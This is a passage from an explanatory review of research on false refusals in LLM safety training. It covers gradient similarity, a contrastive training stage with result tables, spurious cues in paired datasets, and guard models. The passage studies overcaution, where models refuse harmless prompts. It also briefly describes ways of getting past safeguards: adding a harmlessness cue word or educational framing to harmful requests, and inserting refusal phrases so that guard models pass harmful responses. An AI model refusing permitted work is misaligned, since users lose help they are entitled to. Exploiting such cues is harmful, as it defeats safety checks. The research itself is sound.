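The researchers also tracked the refusal probability for individual prompts, which they calculated by adding up the probabilities that a model gave to a fixed list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". It rose and fell together for two prompts, one asking how to eliminate jobs at a company and the other asking about the process for "terminating people I don't like". The second prompt is a debatable example of harm, since "terminating" can mean firing. In the smallest model, even a question about hurricanes briefly reached a refusal probability of about 10%.

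The explanation concerns how training on one prompt changes the response to another. Let s(x) be a model's tendency to refuse prompt x. Its gradient, ∇s(x), lists how much that tendency would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. In simplified form, a training step of size η that makes the model more likely to refuse x has this effect on another prompt x′:

change in s(x′) ≈ η × ∇s(x′) · ∇s(x)

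Suppose a model has two parameters and ∇s(x) is (3, 1). The step then raises the tendency to refuse x itself by 10η. If ∇s(x′) is (2, 1), the step raises the tendency to refuse x′ by 7η. If ∇s(x′) is (−1, 3), the dot product is zero, so learning to refuse x does not change the tendency to refuse x′.

Lu and colleagues estimated a version of this similarity for the first word fragment of the response, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between the harmful prompts and the look-alikes was high and stayed about the same throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning did little to separate them. The measure captures the strength of the influence but not its direction, so the explanation also depends on the parallel rise in refusals.

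### Pushing the two kinds of prompt apart

Lu and colleagues therefore added a short contrastive stage before the safety training. It used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations published by Anthropic. Like the contrastive loss in PairCFR, this stage makes the model's internal representations more alike within each group and less alike between groups, here at a middle layer. Its loss gives each pair of prompts a weight that depends on their similarity, where 1 means that the representations point in the same direction:

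- prompts from different groups: max(0, similarity − 0.25)
- prompts from the same group: max(0, 0.75 − similarity)

A pair of harmful and harmless prompts with a similarity of 0.65 gets a weight of 0.4, and a pair with a similarity below 0.25 gets a weight of zero, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model confuses most. This stage leaves the later layers unchanged and takes less than a minute of computing time.

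The researchers compared this method with ordinary safety training and with a version that simply added the 250 XSTest prompts and suitable answers to the training data. The table gives percentages, and the average for the four outside sets (OR-Bench and three similar collections of harmless prompts) is unweighted. For 938 harmful prompts, the last column gives the share of responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged safe.

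| Model and training | XSTest, answered | OR-Bench, answered | Four outside sets, answered | Harmful prompts, safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 73 | 72 | 77.5 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmless prompts added | 75 | 69 | 77.5 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, contrastive | 98 | 83 | 88.3 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 66 | 34 | 72.0 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless prompts added | 74 | 53 | 77.5 | 95 |
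| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive | 93 | 71 | 88.0 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 79 | 59 | 81.8 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmless prompts added | 84 | 59 | 81.8 | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B, contrastive | 93 | 85 | 91.5 | 91 |

On the outside sets, the contrastive stage beat the version with added harmless prompts by about ten points for every model. Safety on harmful prompts improved for the smallest model and fell by one or two points for the others. (Two of the paper's additional tables give 93% instead of 83% for the smallest model on OR-Bench, probably by mistake.) For the smallest model, the advantage also held when GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, instead of a keyword filter, judged the responses. The method lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 45% to 39%.

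The comparison with added harmless prompts is less fair than it looks, because those 250 prompts made up only about 1% of that version's training data, while the contrastive stage used a balanced mix of harmless and harmful prompts. The models still refused 16% to 26% of the 250 prompts even after training on the answers. Repeating the harmless prompts more often in ordinary training would have been a stronger baseline.

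The theory behind the method is also incomplete. Lu and colleagues claim that making the internal representations less alike lowers an upper bound on the gradient similarity. Their proof shows only that the gradient similarity and the proposed bound are both no greater than a third quantity, which doesn't establish that the similarity lies below the bound. Better support comes from their measurement that the similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes dropped substantially after the contrastive stage, although those look-alikes came from the training prompts.

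### How a pair can give away its label

Lu and colleagues did not match their prompts one to one, and their two groups came from different sources. Researchers wrote the XSTest prompts as short, tidy test questions, while the HH-RLHF prompts come from conversations. A model could separate the two groups by recognising the source of a prompt rather than whether it is harmful. XSTest also contains matched unsafe prompts in the same style, and using them would have made this harder.

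One of the paper's results is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that the model only learned to recognise XSTest's style. During safety training after the contrastive stage, the smallest model became more likely to refuse XSTest's harmful prompts but not its harmless ones. If it had learned only the style, it would have treated both alike. However, the contrastive training had included the harmless prompts but not the harmful ones, so familiarity with the harmless prompts may have contributed to the difference.

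Closely matched pairs remove the difference in source between harmful and harmless prompts, but the words that differ within a pair can become cues, as "no" did in edited contradictions. If many harmless prompts ask how to "prevent" something and no harmful prompt does, a model can learn to answer whenever that word appears. In safety training, a cue for harmlessness is more dangerous than a cue for harm, because a user can add the word to a harmful request and the model may then comply.

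In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) supplemented the 100 pairs in JailbreakBench with 200 written by a language model. They told the model to avoid protective phrases such as "how to defend against" in the harmless prompts, so that these phrases wouldn't become a cue. Models almost never refuse prompts with such phrases, but they refused 18% to 20% of the harmless prompts the team used. The instructions also asked for an educational or analytical framing in about 150 of the 200 harmless prompts. That framing could itself become a cue, and people already use it to disguise harmful requests.

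The political pairs may contain a more basic spurious cue. In both examples that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is a command. A model could get both pairs right by answering questions and refusing commands. It would then wrongly refuse a command to summarise a policy neutrally, and wrongly answer a question that invites it to smear a politician. The test pairs come from the same program as the training pairs, so a high score on them cannot exclude the possibility that the model learned this rule.

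The proportions of the training data make the possibility harder to dismiss. Originals and edits are equally common in counterfactually augmented data, but here the harmful political prompts outnumbered the harmless ones by more than six to one. Names of countries and agencies therefore still predicted refusal, yet the model answered 96% of the harmless prompts in the matched pairs. It must have relied on something that differs within each pair, which could be the user's purpose or the grammar of the request. The unchanged XSTest results are weak evidence that the model didn't learn to answer questions in general, since many XSTest prompts are also questions. It could still have learned to do so only for politics.

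Neither López-Ávila and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report a check for giveaways. Such a check is simpler for natural language inference, where a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. No part of a prompt can be tested alone in that way, because a word like "propaganda" may properly count towards a refusal. But one could train a classifier on features that should not matter, such as the opening word, punctuation or length. If it could distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, the designers would need to rewrite some of the pairs.

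Other safety datasets already contain such cues. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that their harmful prompts contain unusually many words with overtly negative connotations.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two datasets for training guard models, which judge whether a chat assistant's response is harmful. When a response to a harmful prompt contained a refusal phrase, it was almost always labelled "unharmful". Adding a refusal phrase to a harmful response could therefore change a guard model's verdict to harmless, and this also worked on widely used models whose training data is not public.

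Testing on a dataset from a different source can expose such cues. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests malicious-prompt classifiers this way, leaving one whole dataset out of training at a time. Using a language model's internal features, a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, 28% of the top features for detecting malicious prompts were dataset-dependent shortcuts. The equivalent test for refusal pairs would be to train on pairs from one generator and test on pairs from another.

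Making the two prompts in a pair more alike leaves fewer spurious cues to tell them apart, but it also makes their labels less certain. JailbreakBench pairs a request for ransomware with a request, labeled harmless, for a program that encrypts a user's files, though the second program could do much the same damage. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, which rewards a model for answers that are both safe and helpful instead of training it to sort prompts by intent.

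### New prompts, new subjects and new forms of request

A refusal rule can transfer to new prompts of the same kind, to new subjects, or to new forms of request. A rule that transfers in one of these ways may not transfer in the others, just as training on one type of perturbation often didn't help with other types. The table applies this distinction to the political pairs.

| What changes in the test | Example | Evidence from the political pairs |
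|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | A question about another country's border agency | False refusals fell by 29 to 53 points |
| The subject | A question about a religious doctrine | No results |
| The form of request | A command to summarise a refugee policy neutrally | No separate test |
| Subject and form together | "How can I kill a Python process?" | Almost no change on XSTest |

López-Ávila and colleagues have built training pairs about religion but not the matching test set. Training on politics and testing on religion, with the same two forms of request, would show whether the rule depends on the subject. Keeping the subject but making the harmless prompts commands and the harmful ones questions would show whether it depends on grammar. XSTest changes both the subject and the form, so we cannot tell from its result which change stopped the transfer.

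Even transfer to new prompts of the same kind is not automatic. Dherin and colleagues used their pairs to improve a safety instruction, the text that tells a model in advance how to treat harmful requests, and left the model's own parameters alone. They measured the instruction's influence by comparing the model's internal state with and without it:

λ = (length with instruction / length without) × cos θ

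The lengths are those of the two lists of numbers that describe the state, and θ is the angle between them. If the instruction changes nothing, λ is 1. The team then searched for wording, or for numerical substitutes for words, that minimised this loss:

loss = −(average of λ² on harmful prompts) + ρ × (average of (1 − λ²)² on harmless prompts)

A larger ρ puts more weight on keeping the instruction inactive for harmless prompts. On Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, the search found 65 versions with readable added text that reduced both harmful compliance and false refusals on one set of 100 pairs. Only 31 did so on another 100 pairs from the same pool. On this second set, the best version that used numerical substitutes lowered harmful compliance by 3.9 points and false refusals by 4.0, or about four prompts each. No version of the method improved consistently on both XSTest and AdvBench,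 a set of harmful requests.

The contrastive stage has the best evidence of wider transfer. After this stage, all three models answered more prompts from the four outside sets, which cover many subjects and were produced by different people and programs. But these sets, like XSTest, consist mainly of short requests with alarming words, so they test transfer to new subjects and writers more than to new forms of request. Lu and colleagues did not test harmless prompts written in the elaborate style of jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues' models often refused such prompts, even after training on similar ones.
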